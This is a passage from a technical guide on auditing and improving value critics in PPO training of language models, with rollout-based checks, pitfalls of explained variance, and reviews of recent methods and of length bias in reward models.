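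For squared error, there is a simple correction. Split the rollouts from a prefix into two halves with averages $m_1$ and $m_2$. If the critic outputs $v$ and the true value is $V$, then

$$\mathbb{E}[(v-m_1)(v-m_2)] = (v-V)^2,$$

because the sampling errors in the two halves are independent. The product can be negative at a single prefix, but its mean over many prefixes estimates the critic's squared error without bias. A developer who only wants the average error can therefore use many prefixes with a few rollouts each.

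Checks of ranking and direction have no such shortcut. When two next steps differ in value by less than the noise in the rollout estimates, those estimates often rank them in the wrong order. It is best to leave out near-ties, or at least report results with and without them.

### A PPO critic against 256 rollouts

Kazemnejad, Aghajohari and colleagues (2025) audited PPO critics this way in *VinePPO*, using two mathematics datasets and a reward of 1 for a correct final answer and 0 otherwise. They split each solution into reasoning steps, such as lines or clauses, and ran 256 rollouts from every step boundary. Their most detailed results are for DeepSeekMath 7B on MATH, a set of high-school competition problems.

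A value counted as correct if it was within 0.05 of the rollout average. The critic's accuracy started low and gradually rose to 65%. Its mistakes included high values for prefixes from which the policy nearly always failed and low values for prefixes from which the policy nearly always succeeded.

Kazemnejad and colleagues tested how well the critic ranks steps by sampling five possible next steps from the same prefix. For most of training, the critic picked the best one about as often as chance would, and later it improved only slightly. They also found that most steps hardly change the probability of success, so many of these choices were probably between steps of nearly equal value, which are hard for any critic to rank.

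The critic's absolute error grew as the solution progressed. Kazemnejad and colleagues suggest that early steps resemble the training data, so the critic can rely on memorization, while later steps are more varied and require it to generalize. Consistent with this, PPO diverged when they raised the sampling temperature from 0.6 to 1.0, which makes solutions more varied.

### Replacing the critic with rollouts

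VinePPO replaces the critic's value estimate with the average return of nine rollouts, sampled from the current policy at each step boundary. The advantage of a step is the change in this average over the step, and every token in the step gets the same advantage.

These averages were within 0.05 of the 256-rollout reference 70% to 90% of the time. Averages of nine rollouts are noisy, and when the reference is exactly 0.5 they can't come within 0.05 of it, because the nearest possible values, 4/9 and 5/9, are 0.056 away. The high accuracy must therefore come from prefixes with values near 0 or 1, where rollouts almost always agree. The critic's 65% probably also depends heavily on such prefixes.

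VinePPO reached higher test accuracy than PPO with both models and on both datasets. On MATH, each training step took longer, 583 seconds instead of 312 for the 7-billion-parameter model and 380 instead of 80 for the 1.1-billion-parameter one. But VinePPO matched PPO's best accuracy in 2.8 times fewer steps with the larger model and 9 times fewer with the smaller one, so it reached that accuracy 1.5 and 3.0 times faster overall. Results for the smaller model improved as the number of rollouts rose from one to three to nine.

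Kazemnejad and colleagues attribute the gains to better credit assignment, since the two methods differ only in how they estimate advantages. However, the comparison doesn't show how much the critic's errors hurt PPO. Their PPO runs used $\lambda = 1$, so a token's advantage was the final reward of a single response minus the critic's value. If the chance of success is 0.5, that reward has a standard deviation of 0.5. VinePPO's advantage is the difference between two nine-rollout averages, with a standard error of about 0.24. Even with a perfect critic, PPO's advantages would therefore have been noisier than VinePPO's.

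A standard error of 0.24 is still large for judging single steps. In one example from Kazemnejad and colleagues, the model writes $\frac{4+3c}{7}+2$ as a single fraction. The estimated chance of success falls by 0.3 when it rewrites 2 as 14/7 and rises by 0.4 when it combines the fractions. Both steps are correct, and the researchers call them neither meaningfully incorrect nor insightful. With nine rollouts at each boundary, changes of this size could easily be noise.

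### A high score for knowing only the prompt

To rule out undertraining, Kazemnejad and colleagues measured their critics' explained variance, a standard check on critics. It compares the critic's squared error with that of a constant guess at the overall average:

$$\text{EV} = 1 - \frac{\sum (V - \hat V)^2}{\sum (V - \bar V)^2},$$

where $V$ is the true value of a prefix, $\hat V$ the critic's output and $\bar V$ the mean of the true values. A perfect critic scores 1, and always guessing the average scores 0. Their critics scored between 0.7 and 0.9, which they took as a sign of good training. How can such a critic be near chance at choosing the next step?

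One possible explanation is that the critic mostly learned how hard each problem was, though this is not one of their findings. Suppose the policy solves half the prompts 95% of the time and the other half 5%. A critic that uses only the prompt would output 0.95 for every prefix of an easy problem and 0.05 for every prefix of a hard one.

Half of all responses succeed, so the variance of the final reward is 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.25. The critic's average squared error is 0.95 × 0.05 = 0.0475 on both kinds of problem. Measured against final rewards, its explained variance is

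$$1 - \frac{0.0475}{0.25} = 0.81.$$

The score is even higher for most prefixes when measured against true values, as in the formula above. It is 1 at the prompt, where the critic is exactly right, and falls to 0.81 by the end of the response.

This critic gives all five candidate steps the same value, so it can pick the best one only by chance. Its error grows along the response because the true value moves towards 0 or 1 while the critic's output stays the same. It would therefore reproduce both weaknesses that Kazemnejad and colleagues found, even if the network memorized early and late steps equally well. Their real critics probably learned something beyond the prompt, since the critics' ranking improved a little.

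Chen, Dong and colleagues (2026) give more direct evidence for this explanation in *Hista and Numca*. They froze a policy, trained PPO critics on its responses, again with verifiable rewards, and compared the critics' values with the average reward of 20 rollouts from each prefix. The critics' values clustered tightly around the average reward for the prompt, which a developer can estimate without a critic by sampling several responses.

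The table shows mean absolute errors for a 3-billion-parameter policy. The prompt averages came from 40 responses, and the critics had already trained on the data used to test them.

| Type of problem | Prompt average | PPO critic | Average of two rollouts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mathematics with many intermediate numbers | 0.175 | 0.159 | 0.133 |
| General mathematics | 0.208 | 0.187 | 0.160 |
| Science | 0.215 | 0.198 | 0.188 |
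| General questions | 0.202 | 0.185 | 0.139 |
| Programming | 0.157 | 0.144 | 0.113 |

The critic's error was only 0.013 to 0.021 lower than the prompt average's, and an estimate from two rollouts was more accurate than the critic on every type of problem. Some of each error comes from noise in the reference. When the true value is 0.5, even a perfect critic would differ from a 20-rollout estimate by 0.09 on average.

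With a 1.5-billion-parameter policy, Chen and colleagues also tested critics on problems held out from training. The critic's error was 0.161 with $\lambda = 1$ and 0.169 with $\lambda = 0.95$, compared with 0.164 for the prompt average. The policy never changed, so this tests the critic's own $\lambda$ more cleanly than the VC-PPO experiments do, and the result slightly favors Monte Carlo targets.

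To avoid the trap, subtract each prompt's average from the true values before computing the denominator:

$$\text{EV}_{\text{within}} = 1 - \frac{\sum (V - \hat V)^2}{\sum (V - \bar V_{\text{prompt}})^2}.$$

A critic that knows only the prompt's average now scores 0, and anything above that must come from the response.

The same caution applies to other pooled measures, such as AUC, the probability that a random correct response gets a higher score than a random incorrect one. *Unlocking the Critic* (2026) reports an AUC of 0.94 to 0.96 for a critic whose explained variance had reached only about 0.55. In the example with easy and hard prompts, the critic that never reads the response would have an AUC of 0.95 if all prompts were pooled. A high AUC is therefore most informative when calculated among responses to the same prompt.

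### Early and late decisions

An audit of language models acting as agents seems to contradict the finding that critics get worse as a response goes on. Liu, Kai and colleagues (*From Outcomes to Steps*, 2026) tested PPO critics in two simulated environments, one for household tasks and one for online shopping. The environment supplied the reward. They sampled several actions from the same point in an episode, continued the episode to its end several times after each action, and checked whether the critic ranked pairs of actions in the same order as the rollout results.

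The critics did worst on the third of decisions with the most steps remaining, where ordering accuracy was close to the 50% expected from guessing and explained variance was lowest.

Much of the apparent conflict may come from whether the measure is absolute error or how well the critic ranks actions. Early in an episode, most actions leave the chance of success near its starting level, so a critic that always outputs that level has a small absolute error but can't rank the actions. Near the end, one action may lead to a success rate of 0.9 and another to 0.1. Even a crude critic can rank these correctly while its estimates of both are far off.

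Rollout noise also affects early comparisons most. If two actions have true values of 0.52 and 0.48, averages of 20 rollouts put them in the right order only about 60% of the time, so even a perfect critic would score poorly against those averages. Ordering accuracy in Liu and colleagues' experiments went up and down during training, which is a reason to audit several checkpoints.

### Values that move the wrong way

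In *TPPO*, Wang, Li and colleagues (2026) looked at the direction of change. They trained Qwen3-8B-Base on mathematics problems with automatically checked answers and audited the critic at five points during training. Each time, the policy wrote eight responses to each of 64 training prompts. They then sampled 128 continuations from each of nine points in every response, at 10%, 20% and so on up to 90% of its length. The audit took 5.9 million continuations, including those for a second set of runs with their own critic.

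In one response, the model correctly derived $\sin^2 x = 0$ but then wrongly claimed that the only solution was $x = 0$. This claim almost completely ruined the response, lowering the rollout average by 0.992, but the PPO critic's value rose by 0.036. Wu and colleagues had seen critics miss similar mistakes in two samples but had no rollouts to measure how much those mistakes mattered.

Across all responses, the critic's direction accuracy was 50.34% at the first checkpoint and 45.91% at the last. These figures exclude pairs of neighboring points with identical rollout averages, which made up about half of all pairs by the last checkpoint. Many of the remaining differences in rollout average were small enough to be noise, but noise moves direction accuracy towards 50%, so it can't explain a result well below that.

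If most responses succeed, most true changes in value are small rises. A critic whose estimates drift down as a response gets longer would then get the direction of change wrong more often than right, whatever the text contains. Comparing the critic with the always-up baseline, which predicts a rise every time, would help test for this drift.

### Adding up evidence in log-odds

Wang and colleagues propose a different kind of critic, based on an identity for rewards of 0 or 1. With such rewards, the value of a prefix is the probability of success, $V(s) = P(R=1 \mid s)$. When the policy adds token $a$, Bayes' rule gives the new probabilities of success and failure:

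$$P(R{=}1 \mid s,a) = \frac{V(s)\,P(a \mid s, R{=}1)}{P(a \mid s)}, \qquad P(R{=}0 \mid s,a) = \frac{(1-V(s))\,P(a \mid s, R{=}0)}{P(a \mid s)}.$$

Divide the first equation by the second, so that $P(a \mid s)$ cancels, and take logarithms. If $s'$ is the prefix with the new token, then

$$\log\frac{V(s')}{1-V(s')} = \log\frac{V(s)}{1-V(s)} + \log\frac{P(a \mid s, R{=}1)}{P(a \mid s, R{=}0)}.$$

The change in the log-odds of success therefore measures how much more common the token is in successful continuations than in failed ones. The same holds for a string of tokens. In the rice example, the careless policy's value fell from 0.60 to 0.10 when it wrote "14 × 150 = 2,000". Its odds of success fell from 1.5 to 0.11, so this text must be 13.5 times as common in that policy's failed answers as in its successful ones.

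An ordinary critic outputs a separate value at every token. The critic in Tracking-Value PPO (TPPO) outputs a change in log-odds, adds up all the changes so far, and converts the total into a probability:

$$\hat V(s_t) = \sigma\Big(\sum_{i=1}^{t} f_\phi(s_i)\Big).$$

Training compares each of these probabilities with the final outcome, using cross-entropy loss. It needs no extra rollouts or labels for individual steps.

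The identity doesn't guarantee that the network learns the right changes, as Wang and colleagues acknowledge. An ordinary critic with outputs between 0 and 1 could represent the same values, but it would learn them differently. In TPPO, an output of zero leaves the value unchanged, which is a sensible default if most steps hardly affect the outcome. Each output also affects all later values, so training adjusts it using the errors at every later position.

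### Two points of direction, eight points of score

To test the new design by itself, Wang and colleagues kept the policy fixed and trained both kinds of critic with the same cross-entropy loss. Direction accuracy was 50.70% for the ordinary critic (95% confidence interval 49.29–52.13%) and 52.71% for TPPO (51.67–53.77%). When they counted only changes larger than one standard error, the accuracies were 51.14% and 53.94%.

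Training with TPPO instead of PPO raised the policy's average accuracy on seven mathematics benchmarks from 37.5% to 45.9% for Qwen3-8B-Base, and from 34.6% to 41.6% for the 4-billion-parameter version.

A two-percentage-point improvement in direction accuracy seems too small to explain this. The difference was larger during training, at 3.9 to 6.8 points over the last four checkpoints, but each critic was judging responses from its own policy. PPO's accuracy had also fallen below 50% by the end, so part of the difference came from that decline.

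Training can improve without better directions. The main experiments used $\lambda = 1$, so the critic mainly affected how noisy the updates were, which depends on how close its values are to the true ones. On responses to AIME problems, TPPO's absolute error was lower than PPO's at every position tested. The loss function also mattered. An ordinary critic improved when Wang and colleagues gave it cross-entropy loss and outputs between 0 and 1, though it still did worse than TPPO, and TPPO performed badly with squared error.

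However, direction accuracy may understate what TPPO learned, because it counts a change of 0.01 as much as one of 0.99. A critic that catches a few more disastrous mistakes could help the policy a lot while barely raising its average accuracy. This could explain why TPPO beat PPO at $\lambda = 0$, where the policy learns directly from changes in value. Measuring direction accuracy separately for large changes would test this explanation.

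Wang and colleagues also checked how often the critic's advantages had the same sign as advantages computed from rollouts, and TPPO did 15 to 20 points better than PPO over the last four checkpoints. This large gain is weaker evidence than it looks, because simply limiting the critic's outputs could produce much of it. If a critic's outputs stay strictly between 0 and 1, every token gets a positive advantage when the response succeeds and earns a reward of 1, and a negative advantage when it fails. These signs are always right unless the rollout average exactly equals the outcome, in which case the reference advantage is zero. An ordinary PPO critic can output 1.1 for a successful response and get the sign wrong.

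So neither the better task scores nor the advantage signs show that a rise or fall in TPPO's value marks a good or bad step. In the direct test, it did so only slightly more than half the time.

### Running the audit with a preference reward model

VinePPO and TPPO used verifiable rewards, as did Chen and colleagues, while Liu and colleagues used rewards from simulated environments. No one appears to have published a rollout audit of a critic trained on a reward model of human preferences. The procedure for such a critic is the same, but several details change.

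The rollouts must measure the same return that the critic learned to predict. If that return includes the drift penalty, the audit should score each finished response with the reward model and subtract only the penalties on tokens after the prefix. Leaving out these later penalties would make a perfect critic's values look too low. Some developers, including Kazemnejad and colleagues, put the penalty in the policy's loss instead, and the audit should then ignore it. Any rescaling of scores and any special treatment of responses that hit the length limit must also match training.

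Reward-model scores are graded, so their standard error is the standard deviation of the scores divided by $\sqrt{n}$, which can't be calculated in advance from a success rate. The four basil rollouts that scored 2, 2, −1 and 1 have a standard deviation of 1.4. With that much spread, reducing the standard error to 0.1 takes about 200 rollouts. A pilot with 20 or 30 rollouts at a few prefixes would show how much spread to expect.

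A tolerance of 0.05 also has no fixed meaning on this scale. Translating errors into preference probabilities makes more sense. A score difference of 0.2 corresponds to a 55% chance that a labeler prefers the higher-scoring response, so an error of that size is small.

Graded scores do have an advantage for the audit, because the score for a chat response can usually still move a little in either direction. In the mathematics experiments, many prefixes had rollouts that all succeeded or all failed, and nothing the model wrote next could change the average much. But graded scores would require a different design for TPPO's critic, because TPPO's log-odds identity holds only for rewards of 0 or 1.

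Explained variance may be even more misleading when the reward model is trained on preferences. The loss compares only responses to the same prompt, so the model can add 3 to every score for a basil prompt and subtract 2 from every score for a rice prompt without changing the loss. If these offsets have a variance of 4 across prompts, and scores for responses to the same prompt have a variance of 1, a critic that learns only each prompt's average score, including the offset, has an explained variance of 0.8. Measuring explained variance within prompts removes the offsets.

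Passing all these tests shows only that the critic matches the reward model, including its errors. More rollouts can't reveal those errors, because the reward model scores every rollout.

A developer can check for them by asking people to compare finished responses rather than fragments. The developer picks a prefix where the rollouts show a large gap in value between two next steps, such as "daily" and "when dry" in advice on watering basil. They then randomly pair finished responses from the two sides, ask people which response in each pair is better, and compare the share of wins for each side with the reward model's average predicted probability for the same pairs. With 100 pairs, the standard error of the human win rate is at most 5 percentage points. If the reward model predicts that "when dry" will win 73% of the time and people choose it only 55% of the time, most of the gap in value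 between the two steps comes from the reward model rather than from human preferences.

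## Find out what limits a weak critic

An audit can show that a critic's values are wrong without showing why. The cause matters, because a larger network won't help if the labels carry too little information, and more labels won't help a network that can't do the necessary computation. Each possible cause predicts a different result when a developer changes one part of the training:

| Possible cause | Change only this | Result that points to the cause |
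|---|---|---|
| One label per response carries too little information | Train on more responses, or label each prefix with the average of several rollouts | Error on new prompts keeps falling |
| The network can't compute the value in one pass | Let the critic write out its reasoning first | Error falls, though a larger one-pass network doesn't help |
| The loss trains the network poorly | Use another loss with the same ideal output | Error falls with the same network and labels |
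| The policy changes while the critic learns | Freeze the policy and keep training the critic | Error falls after the freeze |

It makes sense to freeze the policy first, because the other tests are hard to interpret while the correct values keep changing with the policy. But a changing policy can't be the whole problem, because the critics that Chen and colleagues trained hardly beat the prompt average even with a fixed policy.

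The shortage of information is easy to underestimate. Suppose two possible next steps have success rates of 0.52 and 0.48. With pass-or-fail labels, about 1,250 responses must take each step before the difference equals two standard errors, and no exact prefix occurs that often in training.

### Larger critics were no more accurate

Shan, Zhong and colleagues (2026) tested the second cause in *Bringing Value Models Back*. They froze the 8-billion-parameter model Qwen3-8B-Base and trained ordinary critics of 0.6 to 14 billion parameters to predict its success on mathematics problems with automatically checked answers. For each critic size, they tuned the learning rate and the amount of training, then repeated the run with ten random seeds. They tested the critics on 14,190 prefixes from 1,024 problems, using the average of 16 rollouts as the true value.

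The mean squared error was about the same at every size, but it varied sharply between seeds.

Generative Actor-Critic (GenAC) instead uses a critic that writes about 300 tokens of reasoning for each segment of about 120 tokens, then gives a score from 0 to 10, which GenAC divides by ten. The critic first learns to imitate reasoning written by GPT-5. It then trains with reinforcement learning, receiving a reward of $1-(r-\hat v)^2$ for predicting $\hat v$ when the outcome is $r$. The best prediction under this reward is still the expected outcome.

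The reasoning critics had lower error at every size, improved as they grew, and varied much less between seeds. Shan and colleagues also tested how often each kind of critic picked the best of several possible next segments, using 32 rollouts per segment as the reference.

| Measure | Guessing | Ordinary critic | Reasoning critic |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mean squared error | – | 0.067 | 0.053 |
| Best of 2 segments | 50% | 60.4% | 71.1% |
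| Best of 4 segments | 25% | 38.8% | 49.2% |
| Best of 8 segments | 12.5% | 20.4% | 33.2% |

The error fell by 20% on problems like those in training and by 39% to 52% on three other sets of problems. Noise in the 16-rollout averages adds as much as 0.016 to both errors, so the real reduction on the first set could be as large as 26%.

A lack of labels can't explain this gap, because the reasoning critics learned from the same kind of labels as the ordinary ones and trained for no longer. A lack of computation doesn't fit the variation between seeds. If one seed reaches a lower error than another, the network can represent the better solution, so the other seed's extra error must come from training. The two kinds of critic also differ in more than reasoning, since GenAC keeps the pretrained output layer, learns from a different training signal and receives a description of the policy. Shan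 and colleagues tested versions without the description and without the GPT-5 examples, but they didn't test one that had to give its score immediately, which would show how much the reasoning contributes.

A policy trained with GenAC reached an average accuracy of 51.9% on six mathematics benchmarks in a single run. Three runs with an ordinary pretrained critic reached 50.4%, 51.2% and 50.9%. Each GenAC training step used about 2.1 times as much compute as a PPO step.

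### What the complexity argument proves

Shan and colleagues explain the failure of larger critics with a result from complexity theory. An ordinary critic passes its input through a fixed number of layers. Theorists have shown that such a network, with limited numerical precision, can only solve problems in the class TC⁰, which contains problems that circuits of fixed depth can solve. The class P contains every problem a computer can solve in a number of steps polynomial in the length of the input. Most theorists believe some problems in P are outside TC⁰ because they need many steps in sequence.

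Feng and Zhong constructed a family of decision problems in which computing the optimal value is as hard as any problem in P. If TC⁰ and P differ, no network of fixed depth can compute these values directly for inputs of every length, but one that writes out enough intermediate steps can.

The proof concerns specially constructed problems, so it doesn't show that the values of ordinary mathematics solutions or chat responses are this hard. It also concerns the value under an optimal policy, while a critic predicts the success of the current one. It rules out exact answers on ever longer inputs, but a useful critic needs only a small average error on inputs of limited length. Finally, the reasoning the proof requires can grow with the problem, while GenAC's critic can use at most 1,024 tokens, a gap that Shan and colleagues acknowledge.

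The argument is still plausible for mathematics. A critic may have to complete a half-finished calculation to predict whether it will end correctly, and it can do little of that work in one pass.

### Reasoning without knowledge of the policy

GPT-5 can reason about mathematics far better than the critics in these experiments, yet its value estimates were poor, with a mean squared error of 0.164. When the prompt also gave the policy's size and average success rate and asked GPT-5 to infer the policy's abilities from the partial solution, the error fell to 0.129. That is still almost twice the error of an ordinary critic that can't reason but has learned from the policy's results.

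GPT-5 can spot a mistake without information about how often this policy corrects such mistakes. The reasoning critic's error was 0.137 after it was trained to imitate GPT-5, and training on the policy's results then reduced it to 0.051. Without the description of the policy, the final error was 0.058.

### The same network with a different loss

A critic can also fail because its loss is hard to train with, even if the loss has the right minimum. *Start Classifying* (2026) tests this by replacing the critic's single output with probabilities for 101 bins, each covering a small range of values. The training target is a bell curve over the bins, centered on the observed return, and the critic learns with cross-entropy loss. PPO uses the mean of the predicted distribution as the value, so the rest of the algorithm doesn't change.

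The main experiment trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B on problems with automatically checked answers. The table shows average accuracy on five sets of competition problems.

| Critic's training target | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| One number, squared error | 15.9% |
| Two classes, success or failure | 15.5% |
| 101 bins, all weight on one bin | 14.9% |
| 101 bins, weight on two neighboring bins | 17.6% |
| 101 bins, bell curve | 18.7% |

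Neither classification alone nor more outputs helped. *Start Classifying* attributes the gain to smoothing, which keeps training from pushing the critic towards extreme predictions. That may be right, but when every reward is 0 or 1, the targets in the third and fourth rows differ only in how they divide weight between adjacent bins, so some of the 2.7-point gap could be chance.

Calibration gives more direct evidence about the critic. On 7,680 prefixes from AIME 2024 problems, with 256 continuations each, the bell-curve critic had a Brier score (a squared error for probability forecasts) 19% lower than the ordinary critic's. Most of the improvement came from prefixes where the policy would probably fail but could still succeed, where the score fell from 0.296 to 0.121. The bell-curve critic was still far from accurate, with an average calibration error of 0.21.

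*Start Classifying* also treats balanced advantages as a sign of a better critic. With the ordinary critic, the average advantage was +0.23 in successful responses and −0.60 in failed ones, compared with about +0.46 and −0.46 for the new one. But if a share $p$ of responses succeeds, any critic that is right on average satisfies

$$p\,\bar A_{\text{success}} = (1-p)\,|\bar A_{\text{failure}}|,$$

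so equal sizes are correct only when half the responses succeed.

These results suggest that the loss is one cause of the critic's weakness. Switching an ordinary critic to cross-entropy also led to an improvement in the TPPO experiments. Comparing critics on a fixed policy would be a cleaner test, because here each critic learned during its own PPO run.

### Giving the critic the answer

In *LE CRITIQUE*, Venkatraman, Dinot and Aitchison (2026) gave the critic extra information that the policy doesn't get, instead of making the critic compute more. In some tasks this information was the correct answer, and in another it was the other responses to the same prompt (sibling responses) with their rewards. At $\lambda = 1$, the extra information doesn't bias the policy's updates as long as it contains nothing from later in the response being evaluated.

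If $z$ is the extra input, then for a fixed policy and one reference answer per prompt,

$$\mathbb{E}[R \mid s, z] = \mathbb{E}[R \mid s].$$

The prompt already determines which answer is correct, and the sibling responses are independent of how this response will continue, so a perfect critic would gain nothing from $z$. If $z$ improves the ordinary critic, that critic is imperfect.

With Qwen3-4B-Instruct as the policy, the extra information improved the critic's explained variance and the policy's reward in all four experiments. The largest gain was in Sudoku, where the policy fills one cell per turn and the critic receives the completed grid. Without that grid, the critic would have to solve much of the puzzle to judge a move. This fits the computation explanation, although the experiment doesn't show whether the critic is unable to solve Sudoku in one pass or hasn't learned how.

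Sibling responses help for a different reason. They show how hard the prompt is for the current policy, so they could make up for scarce labels or for a critic that has fallen behind the policy. In a task about predicting the inputs and outputs of programs, the policy did better when the critic received three other responses and their rewards than it did with either an ordinary critic or the group's average reward. The ordinary critic did slightly worse than the average.

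### Reading value from the policy's own states

*Your Language Model is Its Own Critic* (Choi, Ahn et al., 2026) replaces the separate critic with a linear regression on the policy's hidden states, the internal numbers it computes while processing text. The method, POISE, predicts the average reward for the prompt from the hidden states at the end of the prompt and the end of the reasoning, together with measures of how uncertain the policy was about its tokens.

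The policy generates two responses per prompt, and each response's advantage is its reward minus the reward predicted from the other response. Without this swap, a good response's own states may predict a high reward, which would cancel the credit the response should receive. After training on math problems with checked answers, the policy averaged 50.1% accuracy on seven benchmarks with the swap and 40.7% in a version without it that used one response per prompt.

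The regression often estimated the average reward of eight responses more accurately than a separate critic as large as the policy did, but that critic didn't have access to a complete response. PPO with a token-level critic reached 49.3% on the same seven benchmarks, slightly below POISE.

These results suggest that a prompt's difficulty is easy to extract, so a critic can learn the prompt average with little computation and few labels. They don't show whether a network can learn how its estimates should change within a response, since POISE gives every token in a response the same advantage. If anything, the close result against PPO suggests that the token-level critic's changes within each response helped little.

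### Falling behind the policy

Choi and colleagues checked their estimator every 40 training steps, and its accuracy stayed stable as the policy improved. The estimator keeps learning from recent responses, and its inputs come from the current policy. A changing policy therefore doesn't necessarily make value estimates less accurate, at least for whole prompts.

In simulated control tasks, a critic can be weak simply because it gets too few updates. Wang, Zhang and Gao (2025), in *Improving Value Estimation Critically Enhances Vanilla Policy Gradient*, increased the number of critic updates per round of training. With this change alone, a basic policy-gradient algorithm matched or beat PPO. Language-model developers can try the same change before redesigning the critic.

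Venkatraman and colleagues offer a way to limit the damage. Their second method, TETHER, subtracts this baseline from a response's reward:

$$b = (1-\rho)\,\bar R_{\text{siblings}} + \rho\,V_\phi(s).$$

Here $\bar R_{\text{siblings}}$ is the average reward of the sibling responses. The weight $\rho$ starts at zero, and the algorithm adjusts it after each batch to predict rewards as well as possible. TETHER beat the ordinary critic in all four tasks. The final $\rho$ was highest in Sudoku, even though the ordinary critic gave its worst policy results there. Venkatraman and colleagues suspect that a poor critic early in training held the policy back and that the effects built up over time.

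The weight $\rho$ is also an easy diagnostic. If it stays near zero, the critic provides almost no information beyond the siblings' average reward.

### Which causes remain with human preferences

In all the language-model experiments so far in this section, a program or a known answer determined the reward. With human preferences, a critic can be short of reward-model labels or of human judgments. The developer can get more labels by having the reward model score new responses, as far as the budget allows, but this doesn't add any human judgments.

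*Pretrain Value, Not Reward* argues that people provide no new information about their preferences after they finish comparing responses, so training a reward model and then a critic is equivalent, in terms of information, to training a value model directly on the same data. This is right about preferences, but new rollouts still add information about how the current policy continues a prefix.

Labelers may disagree about the same answer, but a reward model normally gives it the same score every time. Random noise in the human labels therefore becomes fixed error in the scores the critic learns from, and more rollouts don't average it out.

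The computation problem may be smaller for chat. An ordinary reward model computes its score in one pass, so a critic of the same design can in principle match it at the last token. This advantage disappears if the reward model reasons before giving a score. At earlier tokens, the critic must predict what the policy will write, which is probably easier for advice about basil than for a proof but could be just as hard for code or a long factual argument.

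Classification losses could still help, but preference scores have no natural limits, so the developer would have to choose a range for the bins and adjust it if the scores drift. Most chat prompts have no reference solution, but sibling responses and their scores are always available and would at least give the critic information about the arbitrary offset that a reward model can add for each prompt. The policy still changes during training, and it can shift towards responses that the reward model scores inaccurately because it never trained on anything similar.

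### Critics under a noisy reward model

In *VRPO*, Zhu, Dou and colleagues (2025) changed the critic to make it resist errors in the reward. Their critic passes its internal representation through a bottleneck that adds random noise and penalizes unnecessary detail. Extra loss terms keep the representation useful for predicting language, especially at tokens where the prediction is uncertain.

They trained Qwen3-8B on customer-service and other practical dialogues, using a reward model trained on 36,000 labeled examples. GPT-4o then talked with each policy and rated it on three measures of task completion and quality. The table gives the average of the three ratings. The third column shows results for PPO with a method that improves the reward model instead of the critic.

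| Training step | PPO | PPO, improved reward model | VRPO |
|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 85.9% | 85.9% | 85.9% |
| 50 | 88.2% | 85.5% | 88.1% |
| 100 | 81.4% | 81.0% | 88.1% |
| 150 | 52.4% | 55.5% | 85.3% |
| 200 | 48.1% | 49.8% | 83.8% |
| End | 40.1% | 47.7% | 83.8% |

VRPO avoided the collapse but still finished below its starting point. PPO was just as good at step 50, so a developer could have stopped it there and lost nothing. VRPO's main benefit was that the policy took longer to start exploiting the reward model.

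It is unclear how the new critic achieved this. Zhu and colleagues say it corrects noisy rewards, but at $\lambda = 1$ a critic can't change which responses the reward favors on average. At a lower $\lambda$, a critic that ignores part of the reward can weaken that part's influence. Such a critic would predict the reward model's score less accurately, so it could look worse in a rollout audit while producing a better policy. Zhu and colleagues measured their critic only against targets built from the noisy rewards and its own outputs, so their measurements can't show whether its values were closer to what people prefer.

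Their mathematics experiments come closer to such a test because the correct answers are known. They trained the policies on the majority vote of five model answers, which is sometimes wrong, but tested them on the correct answers. For Qwen3-8B, average accuracy across seven benchmarks was 34.6% before training, 34.6% after PPO and 38.1% after VRPO. For the weaker Qwen2.5-7B, the figures were 22.4%, 20.6% and 25.1%. The new critic's benefit was therefore not limited to the quirks of one reward model.

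Ordinary critics don't always fail under a noisy reward model. *DVPO* (Zhu, Xi and colleagues, 2025), by much of the same team, introduces a critic that predicts a distribution of returns and tests it on dialogues from the same dataset. The starting model averaged 86.3%, PPO with an ordinary critic 85.2%, and PPO with the new critic 86.8%. Ordinary PPO lost about one point here but more than 45 in the VRPO experiment, so much of that larger drop may have come from the particular reward model or training setup.

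## Test for length, position and phrasing artifacts

Suppose a critic's value rises whenever the policy adds a paragraph to its answer about basil, whether or not the paragraph is useful. The value then tracks length rather than the quality people meant to judge. This may happen because the labelers or the reward model favor long answers, in which case the critic's higher prediction is correct. It may also happen because the training target includes a term that depends on length, or because the critic's prediction is wrong.

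Rollouts from just before and just after the paragraph can separate these causes. For each point, the test averages the full return that the critic was trained to predict and, separately, the reward model's score. If the critic's value rises by 0.5 across the paragraph, the average return by 0.3 and the average score by 0.2, then the critic's error accounts for 0.2 of the rise, the length term in the target for 0.1 and the reward model for 0.2. Having people compare finished answers with and without the paragraph shows whether they also favor the longer answer.

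### How reward models came to favor length

In *A Long Way to Go*, Singhal, Xu and colleagues (2023) measured how much of PPO's apparent success came from longer responses. They trained 7-billion-parameter models on three datasets: human comparisons of answers to open-ended questions (WebGPT), technical answers ranked by upvotes (Stack), and dialogues with machine-generated preferences (RLCD).

| Measure | WebGPT | Stack | RLCD |
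|---|---|---|---|
| Pairs in which the longer response won | 55.7% | 59.6% | 63.1% |
| Correlation of score with length, same prompt | 0.72 | 0.55 | 0.67 |
| Average tokens before and after PPO | 100 → 230 | 203 → 257 | 59 → 94 |
| Share of reward gain not due to length | 2.0% | 53.4% | 27.2% |

The last row comes from grouping responses by length, in 20-token ranges, and measuring how much PPO raised the reward within each group. The WebGPT figure is rough because answers from before and after training hardly overlapped in length. But with a higher drift penalty, which kept the lengths closer together, the share was still only 15.1%.

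In the WebGPT data, people chose the longer answer only slightly more often than the shorter one, yet the reward model's scores closely tracked length. Singhal and colleagues found that the reward models' predictions had low confidence on most training pairs, and that the confident predictions, including the wrong ones, mostly favored the longer answer.

Singhal and colleagues also ran PPO with a reward based only on closeness to a target length. On WebGPT questions, this policy beat the starting model in 56% of comparisons, compared with 58% for ordinary PPO. The judges were language models, which may favor longer answers, but length alone didn't determine their choices. When the researchers picked the longest of eight responses from the starting model, the answers were longer than the length-trained policy's but won only 48% of the time.

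Balancing the training pairs by length had mixed results. On Stack, it removed the correlation between reward and length but lowered the reward model's accuracy from 70% to 61.9%. On WebGPT, accuracy fell from 61.5% to 52.6%, so the original reward model had learned little apart from length. On RLCD, the correlation hardly changed.

### Newer reward models can err in either direction

*One Bias After Another* (Fein, Lamparth and colleagues, 2026) tested an older reward model and four recent ones on grade-school mathematics. Each problem had a wrong answer, a correct answer of similar length (171 words on average), and a wordier version of the correct answer (477 words on average). A reward model without a length bias should score the correct answer above the wrong one equally often in both versions.

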